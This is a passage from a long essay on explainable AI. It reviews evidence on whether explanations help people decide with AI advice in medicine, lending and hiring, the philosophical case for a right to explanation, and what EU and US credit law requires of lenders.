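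The chess concepts may be a more hopeful case. Schut and colleagues suggest that a truly new concept may need a new word, because any description in existing words would make it sound like something people already know. Chess players have words such as "fork" and "pin" for patterns that would otherwise take a sentence or two to describe. If grandmasters keep recognising one of AlphaZero's patterns, someone may eventually name it, and teachers could then use the name to teach players who will never see the network.

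## Do explanations help the people who use the system?

A doctor who can't tell from an explanation whether an output is right still has to decide what to do with it. In medicine, lending and hiring, the system usually only advises and a person makes the final decision. Buijsman builds his main argument on this. People who defend opaque systems care about accuracy because of its effect on outcomes, but people can make poor decisions even with a very accurate system. If explanations help people use a system better, anyone who cares about outcomes has a reason to want them.

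Buijsman describes an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues (2023) in which people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. They first answered alone. Then they saw the answer of a system that was right 86 percent of the time, and they could change their own answer. They earned more money for correct answers. Participants who got no explanations were right 55.5 percent of the time on their own and 53.9 percent of the time after seeing the system's answers. When they disagreed with the system, they kept their own answer 72 percent of the time.

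Buijsman thinks the participants did badly because they stuck to their first answers, but that can't be the only reason. If the system was right about 86 percent of the reviews they saw, switching to its answer in a random 28 percent of disagreements would have raised their score by about 8.5 points. Either they switched in the wrong cases, or the reviews they saw were unusually hard for the system.

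People can also make the opposite mistake, called overreliance, of following a system's output when it is wrong. An explanation that makes people less likely to reject correct outputs may make overreliance worse, so its combined effect on both kinds of mistake matters.

### When does it pay to overrule the system?

Suppose a system chooses between two answers and is right in 900 of 1,000 cases. A user who overrules a wrong answer gets the case right, and a user who overrules a right answer gets it wrong. If she overrules a share w of the wrong answers and a share r of the right ones, her share of correct decisions is

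0.9 × (1 − r) + 0.1 × w

This is more than 0.9 only if w is more than 9r. To beat the system, she has to overrule more than nine times as large a share of its wrong answers as of its right ones. If she catches half of the errors, she breaks even when she overrules about 5.6 percent of the right answers:

| User | Wrong answers overruled (of 100) | Right answers overruled (of 900) | Correct decisions (of 1,000) |
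|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the system | 0 | 0 | 900 |
| Overrules selectively | 50 | 20 | 930 |
| Breaks even | 50 | 50 | 900 |
| Overrules too readily | 50 | 90 | 860 |
| Rarely overrules | 10 | 10 | 900 |

For a system that is right a share p of the time, the ratio has to exceed p / (1 − p). That is 1.5 for a system that is right 60 percent of the time and 99 for one that is right 99 percent of the time, so the better the system, the harder it is for a person to improve on it. (This treats all mistakes as equally bad. If missing a tumour is far worse than ordering an unnecessary test, a doctor can sensibly overrule many more of the system's all-clears.)

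The table also shows why researchers learn little by asking whether explanations increase trust. The user who breaks even and the user who rarely overrules the system make the same number of correct decisions. If an explanation made the first user behave like the second, she would rely on the system more but be no more accurate.

People only roughly match their reliance on a model to its stated accuracy. In a 2019 experiment by Yin and colleagues, participants who were told that a model was 95 percent accurate agreed with it 81 percent of the time, while those told it was 60 percent accurate agreed 75 percent of the time.

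A more accurate system can lead to worse decisions. Buijsman reports that Dell'Acqua (2022) had 181 professional recruiters evaluate 44 job candidates with help from an AI system. Recruiters whose system was 85 percent accurate spent less time, clicked less and did worse overall than recruiters whose system was 75 percent accurate. Experienced recruiters did better than the others with the weaker system but worse with the stronger one, apparently because they were more likely to think for themselves.

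### How much do explanations add?

In *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, Haag (2026) pooled 33 studies of explainable AI (XAI) in which people sorted cases into categories. People who received a system's answers with explanations did moderately better than people who worked alone, by 0.52 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores vary).

Most of the gain seems to have come from the answers rather than the explanations. Among 7,706 participants, those who received both scored only 0.09 standard deviations higher than those who received the answers alone, with a 95 percent interval from 0.01 to 0.16. If scores follow a bell curve, a random person with explanations would outscore a random person without them about 52.5 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if explanations had no effect.

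Even this estimate may be too high. The gain was 0.28 in the studies with a high risk of bias and 0.05 in those with a low risk. When Haag left out the high-risk studies, the average fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant. The type of explanation made no clear difference. The gain was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for similar examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals. Most of the studies used post-hoc methods, so the results provide little evidence about models that people can read directly.

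The average effect can be small even if explanations help on some tasks and do harm on others. Haag found moderate variation between studies, and most of it came from a few unusual results. He suggests that an explanation has to suit the task, which is plausible, but we can't tell from his data which explanation suits which task.

In another meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) applied a stricter test, asking whether a person and a system together do better than the better of the two alone. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) reports that across 74 studies, on average, they did not. The combination did better than either alone when people were better than the system, and worse than the system alone when the system was better. This fits the expectation that overruling the system helps more when people are better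 at the task than it is. Explanations did not make the combination do better than the better of the two alone.

### Trust without better judgement

Some recent experiments show that explanations can change what people do without improving their decisions. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compares people who saw only an AI system's prediction with people who also saw an explanation written by a language model. All groups followed right predictions more often than wrong ones. The explanations made people follow the system more, but largely when it was wrong, and accuracy did not meaningfully change. The researchers found this pattern in an exploratory analysis, so it should be tested again before anyone relies on it heavily.

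In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants doing a difficult task were right 37.0 percent of the time alone, 49.8 percent after seeing the AI system's answer and 48.8 percent after then seeing its explanation. Their confidence rose although the explanation had not made them more accurate. The researchers had told them that the system was right about 76 percent of the time, so most of them would probably have done better by copying its answers. The published statistics imply that the study had only about 27 participants, enough to show the large gain from the answers but not to rule out a small effect of the explanations.

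In other studies, explanations improved people's scores without clearly helping them judge the advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations increased "appropriate reliance", which counts both following right advice and overruling wrong advice as successes, by 2.1 percentage points with one form of advice and 3.8 with another. But it found no evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong. When most of the advice is right, people can raise their score just by agreeing more often.

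*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only cases in which the AI's advice was correct, as the paper acknowledges. In such a test, anything that makes people more likely to follow the advice will make them more accurate, even a nonsensical explanation.

### Are doctors any different?

Doctors know more about their cases than most participants in online experiments, so explanations might help them more. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of studies with clinicians, seems to support this. Of 34 studies that measured the effect of explanations on clinical decisions, 23 reported improvements. Trust or confidence rose in 24 of the 33 studies that assessed it.

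But a study can report an improvement without showing that the explanations caused it. In one study the review counts, neurosurgeons' accuracy rose from 82.5 percent to 88.5 percent when they received a system's diagnoses with heat maps. Those figures don't separate the effect of the heat maps from that of the diagnoses, which may account for most of the rise.

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, another review, found that wrong recommendations substantially lowered clinicians' performance. Explanations often increased clinicians' trust in very good systems and reduced it in error-prone ones, which is what a hospital would want. But explanations sometimes made clinicians more likely to accept a wrong recommendation.

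The same review found that junior clinicians, who had more to gain from AI advice, tended to trust it more than experienced ones did. So clinicians as a group may trust the advice about the right amount. But individual clinicians often couldn't tell which recommendations to reject, and the right level of trust on average doesn't protect a patient whose clinician accepts a bad one.

### Would practice help?

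Most of these experiments may underestimate how much explanations help. Berger and colleagues found that in the studies Vaccaro's team had collected, participants typically worked through about 30 cases in one session, without practice. Only 10 of the 74 studies told participants the right answer after each case.

Explanations could help users a lot if they learn from experience which ones tend to accompany errors. A radiologist who sees a heat map highlight a chest tube has no particular reason to worry the first time. But if she later learns that the diagnosis was wrong, and the same thing happens five more times, she may start to distrust the system whenever the tube lights up. She can then use the heat map to spot possible errors, even if she has no idea how the network works.

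In the studies that gave explanations without feedback, people and systems together did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. With both explanations and feedback, they did about 0.3 better, but the interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48, so the true effect could be zero. None of the studies randomly assigned feedback, and the few that provided it may also have used easier tasks or weaker systems. Berger and colleagues therefore have a good reason to run new experiments, but hospitals don't yet have a remedy they can adopt.

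Feedback also has limits outside the laboratory. Lenders and radiologists learn of some of their mistakes late or never. Even when the evidence is available, people may not use it. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* reports that physicians "struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts AI suggestions". The researchers had not told participants whether the system had been tested, and suspect that participants assumed it made no errors. A hospital could at least prevent that assumption by telling its doctors how often the system is wrong.

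### Making an answer cheaper to check

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, prove a result that helps to explain why the average gain is so small. Let X be everything in the patient's file, including everything the model used, Ŷ the system's output and Z the explanation. R is the average result that an ideal user can achieve with the information in brackets. Then

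R(X, Ŷ, Z) = R(X, Ŷ)

An explanation adds nothing for an ideal user, meaning someone who learns everything they could from the patient's file and the system's output. A program calculated the explanation from those two sources, so it can't contain any other information about the patient. Explanations can help real people only because they miss some of what they could learn from the file.

Explanations could still help a lot. The prime factors of a large number add no information to the number either, but they are slow to find and quick to check. An explanation may likewise point out something that a doctor can check quickly but would be slow to find herself. Unlike the ideal user, she also doesn't know exactly how likely each outcome is given the file and the output, so an explanation may teach her something about the system, such as that it responds to markers in the corner of an X-ray.

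Guo and colleagues also estimated how much an ideal user could learn from an explanation without the file. For decisions based on chest X-rays, LIME, SHAP and examples of similar patients all gave much less useful information than the files did. A doctor who looked at the heat map instead of the scan would therefore miss most of the useful information.

Whether people check an answer probably depends on how long checking takes. Suppose a check takes six minutes and catches half of the errors. If the system is wrong in 10 percent of cases, a user finds one error in every 20 checks, or one every two hours. If it is wrong in 1 percent, she finds one every 20 hours. Most people would give up long before that, and the recruiters with the better system may have done something similar. An explanation that cut each check to 30 seconds would reduce the time needed to find an error to 10 minutes for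 the first system and 100 minutes for the second.

The experiments in which explanations helped mostly fit this account. Buijsman reports that Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) and de Jong and colleagues (2025) used explanations designed for the task so that people could check the system more easily. Overreliance fell and performance improved. De Jong and colleagues deliberately gave partial explanations, so some of the benefit may have come from making people think.

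Spatola (2024) gave people reasoning puzzles and a chatbot that supplied either answers alone or answers with explanations. Those who got only answers relied on the chatbot more, and they relied on it just as much after it started making more mistakes. The people who had relied on it most at the start did worst overall. Explanations seem to have kept the others more alert, whereas the persuasive explanations had the opposite effect. One possible reason is that people can check an argument about a puzzle step by step but have no way to test a fluent story about a prediction.

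If that is right, explanations should help most where the answer can be checked. Suppose a lawyer uses a system to find out whether an 80-page contract allows her client to leave early. If it answers yes and cites clause 14, she can read the clause in a minute. If it answers no, it has no clause to cite, and she has to read all 80 pages to check. Similarly, a mark on a mammogram helps a radiologist check a suspected tumour, but a scan reported as clear has no mark to look at.

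Forecasts are even harder to check. If a loan officer learns that the model took ten points off the woman's score because she owes £9,000, the officer can check whether the bank has recorded her debts correctly, which may reveal a typing error. But the explanation doesn't let the officer check whether she would repay the loan.

In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should judge explanations of models by the decisions they make possible. They point out that a radiologist needs to know whether a diagnosis depends on clinically relevant features, and she can't learn this from a list of active pixels. Someone has to translate the list into medical terms, and she may not have time to do it herself.

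Even honest and patient people may run out of time to explain something. *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin, 2025) models an explanation as a search for something that both sides already understand and that leads to the new idea. Each failed attempt takes time and makes it less likely that such common ground exists, so it can be rational to stop before finding it and trust the system. The model leaves out much of what happens in a conversation, but it describes explanations in a busy clinic fairly well.

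### Is Buijsman's argument sound?

Buijsman responds to the disappointing experiments by arguing that people who see the usual explanations are also no better at predicting what the system will do next. People who understood the system should be able to predict it, so he concludes that current methods don't really explain it. On his reading, the experiments show that these explanations fail, but leave open whether a real explanation would help.

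That is a fair point about what the experiments prove, but a hospital has to choose among the explanations that exist today. Buijsman also says that people explain important decisions to one another because this leads to better decisions. That may be true, but people can question each other, and most of the explanations in these experiments were fixed displays.

He grants that if an opaque system still leads to better results, outcomes give no reason to replace it with a less accurate system that people can explain. The Swedish screening trial, which measured what radiologists and the system achieved together, seems to be such a case. So his argument mainly shows that testers should measure the decisions people make with the system, not only the system's accuracy. It gives a reason to require explanations only where they improve those decisions.

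### Giving the system a different job

Since good explanations are hard to get, Buijsman suggests changing what the system does. Its output should not be a draft of the final decision that a person then approves or rejects. He gives three examples:

- **Sepsis.** A system that Zhang and colleagues described in 2024 suggests possible diagnoses and the tests that would best reduce the uncertainty. The doctor decides whether the patient has sepsis from the test results, which she knows how to interpret.
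- **Insurance claims.** In an arrangement that Zerilli and colleagues described in 2019, a system pays claims automatically if they score high enough. An employee examines all the others without AI assistance, and ends up paying a sizable share of them.
- **Mammograms.** In the Swedish trial ScreenTrustCAD, one radiologist and one AI system read each mammogram independently. If either suspected cancer, the woman went on to the next stage.

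In each case, a person can explain the decision that matters most without mentioning the model. The doctor can point to the blood tests, and the employee can say why she rejected a claim. Nobody has to decide whether to follow an opaque output on the same question, so in theory nobody can rely on it too much or too little.

*The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence*, a review, reports that one radiologist and an AI system found 261 cancers, while two radiologists reading the same women's mammograms found 250. The difference is small, but with the AI system, the first reading needed only one radiologist instead of two.

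### Does the problem come back?

Acting on either reader's suspicion catches more cancers but also causes more false alarms. Suppose each reader catches 70 percent of cancers and wrongly flags 3 percent of healthy women. If their mistakes are independent, together they catch

1 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.91

or 91 percent of cancers, but they wrongly flag about 5.9 percent of healthy women. Screening programmes therefore need some way of sorting the flags.

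*AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* describes ordinary screening at Karolinska University Hospital in Stockholm. When either reader flags a mammogram, two radiologists discuss it and decide whether to recall the woman. Buijsman's account of ScreenTrustCAD doesn't include this discussion. If a hospital replaces a reader with AI but keeps the discussion, the two radiologists will still have to decide, at that later stage, how much to rely on a flag that the system can't explain.

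It is a milder version of the problem, though. Suppose 50 of 10,000 women have cancer. On the figures above, the AI system correctly flags 35 of them and wrongly flags about 300 healthy women, so only about one flag in ten is right. By the same arithmetic, radiologists can now do better than the system even if they are fairly bad at judging when to overrule it. But they also have to avoid dismissing the 35 correct flags, some of which will be for tumours that no radiologist noticed. A mark on the scan would help them recognise those flags as correct.

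When a system suggests tests for sepsis, the risk is that it leaves out the right one. A doctor can then explain her diagnosis perfectly from the tests she ordered and still miss an infection. Buijsman recognises that his argument assumes doctors will remain good at choosing tests. They may lose that skill if the system does most of the choosing for years.

A recent study of autism diagnosis suggests that early advice can mislead people as much as late advice. The system in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* advised clinicians before they decided. Clinicians were right 62.5 percent of the time when it suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0 percent of the time when it did not. Part of this gap may exist because the children the system misjudged were also harder for clinicians to diagnose. The system did suggest a diagnosis, though, which is closer to the final decision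 than suggesting tests.

The insurance arrangement avoids this problem best, because the system can only approve claims. If it wrongly pays a claim, the company loses money and the customer has no reason to complain. Even so, an employee who receives a claim knows that the system did not approve it, and may read it more suspiciously. The company describes these claims as complicated cases that need human attention, which probably helps. It could test for this suspicion by mixing in some claims that the system would have paid and counting how many of them the employees reject. It should also check whether the system sends one group's claims to the slower queue more often than another's.

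None of these arrangements removes the need to test the system where it will be used. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* evaluated Google's mammography system on 115,973 past mammograms from the British health service. In a simulation, replacing the second reader with the system increased cancer detection by 17.7 percent and reduced reading time by 32 percent. But when the researchers ran the system at 12 sites, without letting it affect patients' care, they found a distribution shift and had to adjust the score at which it flagged a scan. If that score had been wrong, an independent AI reader would have kept flagging too many or too few women until somebody compared its flags with those in the earlier test.

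A bank could copy the insurer by letting its model approve loans but not refuse them. This would save less money, since officers would have to examine every application the model did not approve. A wrongly approved loan can also hurt both the borrower and the bank. But the woman who owes £9,000 would get her answer from an officer who had looked at her case and could give their own reasons for refusing.

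## What is owed to the person the decision is about?

Suppose a careful trial showed that the bank's officers and its model made the same number of mistakes and spread them equally fairly. People who care only about outcomes would have no reason to prefer the officers. But several philosophers think the refused woman would still have a complaint if the bank used the model and nobody could tell her why it turned her down.

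### Speaking up for oneself

The best-known argument for this is Kate Vredenburgh's, in *The Right to Explanation* (2022). She starts with Josef K. in Kafka's *The Trial*, who is arrested one morning and never learns the charge. Because nobody told him the rule, he could not have avoided breaking it, and he can't show that he kept it. Vredenburgh thinks something similar happened to teachers in Washington, D.C., after the city introduced a model called IMPACT to identify poor performers. Some teachers lost their jobs and could not find anyone to explain why.

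These people lacked what she calls informed self-advocacy, a group of abilities that let people look after their own interests within an institution. People who have them can comment on the institution's rules, plan their lives around those rules, and hold decision-makers to account for mistakes. These abilities are most needed where others have power over people who can't easily walk away. The woman can do without film recommendations much more easily than she can do without credit.

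Vredenburgh says this interest supports a right only if it is important and under threat, explanations protect it better than the alternatives do, and the burden of providing them is tolerable. She expects resistance to the claim that explanations protect it better, since evidence of unfairness might be enough. She discusses Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skilled service jobs in 2012 and 2013. He was qualified, but every employer rejected him. All the applications included a personality test, and a friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had bipolar disorder. His father, a retired lawyer, saw that the tests might be discriminatory and complained to the federal agency that deals with discrimination.

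So evidence was enough for Behm, who never received an explanation. Vredenburgh replies that most people in his position don't have a father who is a lawyer. They would not have known what the test was supposed to measure or why that mattered for the job, so they would have seen nothing to object to. That seems right, but the case shows at least as clearly that people need a lawyer, and her proposal does include free experts.

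She also asks decision-makers for less than people might expect. They would describe the main rules and give the reasons for them, without reconstructing how the system handled each case. Her example is an Australian program for detecting welfare overpayments, which spread a person's yearly income evenly across the year. Suppose a fruit picker earned 26,000 dollars in six months and claimed benefits for the other six, when he earned nothing. The program would count about 1,000 dollars of income for every fortnight and wrongly flag his benefits as overpaid. Anyone with seasonal work who hears the rule can see what is wrong with it.

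People wrote that rule. For neural networks, Vredenburgh relies on software that builds a simpler copy with readable rules, and she describes such explanations as possible and easy to produce. They are certainly easy to produce, but the copy can be inaccurate, as Rudin warns. The woman would then be planning her life around a rule the bank does not use.

### Autonomy and public power

Buijsman lists two other arguments of this kind, from autonomy (Vaassen, 2022) and from legitimacy (Lazar, 2024). Vaassen worries that people can't shape their lives according to their own goals if they don't know the basis for decisions that change their lives. This is close to Vredenburgh's point about planning, but it applies even when the person can't do anything about the decision itself. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, gives the example of an insurer that rejects an applicant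 because of an existing illness. The applicant can't get rid of the illness, but once he knows the reason, he can look for a different insurer or vote for a different health system. If he learns instead that the insurer used a lottery, he can at least stop wondering what he did wrong.

According to MINT Research's *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation, in Oxford Studies in Political Philosophy*, Seth Lazar holds that governing power has to meet a publicity requirement, which means that people can widely know about it and challenge it if need be. Opaque systems may make this impossible. According to Taylor, Lazar also thinks the people who authorise the power should be able to determine that it is being used legitimately and with proper authority.

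By this argument, all citizens are owed an explanation, including those who got the loan or the benefit. The argument fits a welfare office better than a small bank, because citizens authorise only the welfare office, though a handful of banks that all used the same credit score would together have considerable governing power. Voters who want to know whether an office is acting within its authority need its rules, its error rates and the name of whoever is responsible, and would learn very little from the reason for one refusal.

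### Is the demand too high?

Taylor accepts that explanations would be good to have but doubts that people have a right to them. A right imposes a burden on somebody, so defenders of a right to explanations have to show that the benefit is worth the burden and that explanations can be provided at all.

Taylor starts from the idea that people explain an event by finding what made a difference to it. If a bank refuses a mortgage because the applicant has no long history of borrowing, the missing history made the difference, but the applicant may reasonably ask why. Perhaps people who have repaid earlier loans are more responsible borrowers, or perhaps a long history is just a sign of being well off, in which case the bank is favouring the rich. To judge whether the refusal was fair, the applicant needs to know which it was, and Taylor thinks this amounts to asking for the decision-maker's reason.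 A trained model doesn't have reasons, so she compares asking it for one to asking a cloud why it rained on her.

She also doubts that engineers can reliably find what made the difference in very complex systems. If they could, she says, institutions would have to disclose far more than anyone ever asked of actuaries and bank managers.

Her doubt about finding difference makers is probably too pessimistic for single decisions, since the bank can test a counterfactual by running the model again. The point about reasons is harder to answer, but the bank's managers have reasons even if the model has none. They chose the inputs and the target, and they can say why they think it is fair to count a borrowing history. Taylor objects that companies usually keep their reasons secret, but a law can require companies to disclose them.

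Huang and Grote report two other criticisms. Grote and Paulo (2025) argue that people need statistical training and knowledge of the field to interpret an explanation of an algorithm correctly, and that most of those affected have neither. They would prefer a system like drug approval, in which independent institutions establish that a product is safe. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) object to how transparent institutions would have to be, and deny that the right exists.

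Taylor proposes judging systems by their outcomes instead. If a system keeps favouring the rich, that is enough to condemn it, however it works inside. This works well for patterns across thousands of people. But she admits that it is unclear how information about outcomes would protect an individual's autonomy, and the woman would learn nothing about her own refusal from a table of refusal rates. Huang and Grote likewise argue that all these critics leave out the individual's agency, but they don't say how much we should give up to protect it.

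### Can the bank justify the system instead?

Babic and colleagues, who want decisions to be justified rather than explained, apply their view to a hospital that uses a model to decide who receives the few donated organs. They argue that people mainly need to know whether the resulting distribution is fair, and an account of the model's calculations doesn't show that. They think people can trust the model without understanding it if it is reliable and somebody can give good moral reasons for how it distributes benefits and harms.

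They also argue that understanding can reduce trust. They imagine a simple, transparent program for allocating organs that uses all the right factors but also lowers a patient's chances by a tenth if he drives a red sports car. Nobody who understood the program would trust it. The example shows that transparency doesn't make a rule fair, but it is an odd one for their side, because people lose trust in the program for a good reason that they would not have found if it had been opaque.

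Huang and Grote use "justification" for anything that bears on whether using the model on the whole population is defensible, such as test results, fair treatment of groups and a legitimate purpose. Applicants can't run validation studies, so experts have to produce this evidence and the bank has to show that it exists.

Recourse assumes that the decision was sound and that both sides want to help the applicant succeed next time. If a firm tells a rejected applicant that he would have got an interview with one more internship, he can go and find one, but if it tells him that he would have got the interview had he been three years younger, he has no recourse.

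Someone who wants to contest a bank's decision suspects that it was wrong, and the bank may prefer that she doesn't find out. For Huang and Grote, she needs only enough at this point to show that an error is a serious possibility, so that the bank has to review the decision.

A justification can't replace the other two. If a model judges 95 percent of applicants correctly, the bank may be justified in using it, but the model will still get 500 out of 10,000 applicants wrong. The argument that the model is reliable applies equally to those 500 people, and it gives none of them a way to show that the model was wrong about them.

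### What one sentence reveals

A year after being refused, the woman applies again. She still earns £30,000 and owes £9,000, but she has now been in her job for five years, so her score is 30 + 10 − 10 = 30. She needs 35. The bank refuses her and tells her that it would have approved the loan if her income had been £5,000 higher.

This is true, and it gives her some recourse, although paying off £1,000 would be easier. But suppose that something has gone wrong and she should have got the loan. Whether the sentence helps her to find out depends on the error:

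| What went wrong | Does the sentence help her find it? |
|---|---|
| Her salary is £40,000, but the bank used a year in which she took three months of unpaid sick leave | Yes. She learns that income was decisive and can explain that the year was unusual |
| She earns £36,000, but the bank recorded £30,000 | No. She will probably think that she needs to earn £41,000 |
| She owes £900, but a clerk typed £9,000 | No. The sentence doesn't mention debts |
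| The debt limit should be £80,000, but a programmer typed £8,000 | No. The sentence doesn't mention the limit |

A small change of wording would help with the second error. If the bank told her it would have approved the loan at an income of £35,000, she would see that she already earns more. Huang and Grote make a similar point with an applicant whose debts look too high for her income because of a clerical error. They also think explanations are an inefficient way of catching such errors. It is much simpler for the bank to show applicants the data it holds and ask them to check it. That would reveal the wrong income and the wrong debts, though not the wrong limit.

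The sick leave case differs because the record is accurate. In Huang and Grote's example, a model rates a man as at high risk of chronic fatigue because he is vegan. This makes sense for most people, since vegan diets tend to contain less iron and a lack of iron causes fatigue. But he has thalassemia, and patients with this condition tend to have too much iron. If he learns that the prediction depends on his diet, he can argue that the usual pattern doesn't apply to him, though he has to know a fair amount of medicine to do so.

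The sentence can also hide discrimination. Suppose another bank's model ignores debts but takes ten points off every woman's score. Her score there would also be 30, and that bank could truthfully tell her the same thing.

### Which explanation should she get?

But many counterfactuals are true of the same refusal, and the bank decides which one to send. The usual software looks for the smallest change. That is reasonable for recourse, since people want to know the easiest way to get the loan. However, the statements useful for contesting a decision are mostly about things people can't change, such as their race, sex or age, so a program that looks for practical advice will leave them out.

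Huang and Grote argue that an applicant should be able to rely on any counterfactual that involves a forbidden input, even if a smaller change to another input would also have changed the decision. A man who would have got the job if he were white has a complaint, even if another year of experience would also have got him the job, and even if race wasn't the main reason for his rejection.

It isn't enough to check each forbidden input separately. Suppose a model adds three points for being white and three for being a man, and a Black woman scores 30 where she needs 35. Changing her race alone would bring her to 33, and so would changing her sex alone. Changing both would bring her to 36, and she would be approved. With k yes-or-no inputs of this kind, the bank would have to check

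2ᵏ − 1

combinations, which is 3 for two inputs, 31 for five and 1,023 for ten. A computer can do this quickly. But nobody could read all the results, and a bank that sends only some of them can choose the ones that suit it.

### Letting applicants question the model

Huang and Grote therefore propose letting applicants choose the questions. Each person could query the model a limited number of times, changing anything in her application to see what the decision would have been. The woman might change her sex and find that she is still refused. She might also change her debts and find that the model refuses her at £8,001 but approves her at £8,000. She wouldn't know that the limit is a typing error, but she could ask the bank why one pound matters so much, and somebody there would have to look it up.

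This gives the bank less opportunity to pick convenient explanations, and lets people use what they know about themselves. Behm knew about his illness and had received no complaints about his behaviour in earlier jobs. No program that generates explanations automatically would have connected these facts to the test.

Behm might not have known it either, so applicants would also need help choosing their questions. Huang and Grote compare an applicant to a patient with a headache who can't say which change in his habits matters until a doctor asks. They suggest giving applicants a summary of the inputs the model relies on most, and paying case workers who know the law, the field and previous complaints. These case workers would be similar to Vredenburgh's free experts.

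Queries have to be limited because the answers leak information about the model. With yes-or-no answers, six queries are enough to find the smallest sufficient pay rise among 50 possible amounts, since each query can rule out about half the remaining amounts. Someone with thousands of queries could reconstruct much of the model, or work out private facts about the people in its training data. Applicants who understand the model can also tailor their applications to it, and Huang and Grote expect privileged people to be better at this.

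The proposal also misses some discrimination. If the model never receives the applicant's sex but marks down part-time workers, who are mostly women, then changing "woman" to "man" on the form won't affect the decision. Finding this discrimination requires comparing outcomes for many men and women, as Taylor recommends. Queries are for people who have some idea of what went wrong in their own case, and they seem clearly better for that narrower purpose than a single sentence the bank chooses. Huang and Grote don't claim that their scheme is the only way to do this, and they leave open how much it is worth spending.

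### What European law requires

If the bank operates in the European Union, the woman already has some of these rights. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly serious effects on them. There are exceptions, for example where the decision is necessary for a contract, but even then the person can give her own view, contest the decision and demand that a human intervene. Article 15(1)(h) entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

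Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this amounts to a right to explanation. The EU's Court of Justice has since settled much of the dispute in two cases that arose from credit scores.

In the first case, a lender refused a German woman a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA assessed her negatively. SCHUFA told her her score and roughly how it calculates scores, but withheld the inputs and their weights as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplies scores and that lenders make the decisions. In December 2023 the court held, in C-634/21, that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the woman could not have obtained an explanation from either company, because the lender couldn't explain the score and the agency wouldn't have had to.

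In the second case, C-203/22, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract for about 10 euros a month because Dun & Bradstreet Austria had automatically assessed her as a poor credit risk. Dun & Bradstreet would not sufficiently explain how it had made the assessment. On 27 February 2025 the court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company had actually applied to her data to reach the result. The explanation had to be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. If the company believes that an answer would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the regulator or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's.

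The court also suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation. So a bank could partly meet its duty with a sentence like the one about £5,000, even though that sentence hid three of the four errors in the table. An applicant who wants to contest a decision would do well to ask for her data at the same time, as Article 15 allows.

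Two newer laws add to this. Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive, Directive (EU) 2023/2225, has applied since 20 November 2026 and covers most consumer loans up to 100,000 euros, but not mortgages. When a lender's assessment of a consumer involves automated processing of personal data, she can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing, give her own view, and have the lender review the decision. Unlike the rights in Article 22 of the GDPR, these apply even if the decision wasn't solely automated, so a bank can't avoid them by having an employee approve whatever the model recommends.

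Article 86 of the AI Act is broader in one way, because it covers high-risk systems in fields such as employment and education as well as credit. The affected person can ask whoever used the system to explain its role and the main elements of the decision. But the right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. Amendments in 2026 postponed the duties for these high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so it arguably took effect in August 2026 as planned. But it protects only people affected by high-risk systems, and a company could argue that no system counts as high-risk until the postponed rules apply in December 2027.

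### What American lenders have to say

American lenders have had to give reasons for much longer, under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it. A lender that refuses credit has to give the applicant the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. It can't just say that she failed to reach the required score or didn't meet its internal standards.

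The reasons can be very short, though. According to the official commentary on Regulation B, a lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help her. The lender can write "length of residence" without saying that she hasn't lived at her address for long enough. The woman's notice might therefore list her debts and her income without giving figures for either. That would prompt her to check both, so it would be more likely than the sentence about £5,000 to reveal that a clerk had typed £9,000 for £900. It would be less useful for recourse, since she wouldn't know how much to pay off.

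In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued guidance that lenders still have to give specific reasons when they use complex algorithms. The bureau withdrew dozens of guidance documents in May 2025, under a new administration. But the duty itself comes from the Act and the regulation, and neither makes an exception for models that are hard to understand.

### Would the usual methods satisfy these laws?

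The Court of Justice didn't prescribe a technical method, but its standard of the principles "actually applied" is hard for some popular methods to meet. LIME's loss of 3.4 points per £1,000 of debt is not a principle the bank applied. SHAP's figure of −7 points is correct, but few applicants would understand it, and the bank could change it by choosing a different comparison group.

A tested counterfactual is easier to defend, but it describes only one consequence of the principles. With a readable model, the bank could tell her its whole rule in one concise, accurate sentence. If the bank had sent her data along with it, that sentence would have exposed every error in the table.

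The law doesn't forbid opaque models, but it gives lenders a reason to avoid them where a readable one is nearly as accurate. A bank with an opaque model can probably come closest to meeting what it owes an applicant by giving her the data about her, a plain description of what the model uses and why, and a few counterfactuals, including some she has chosen.

### Is it good if fewer people appeal?

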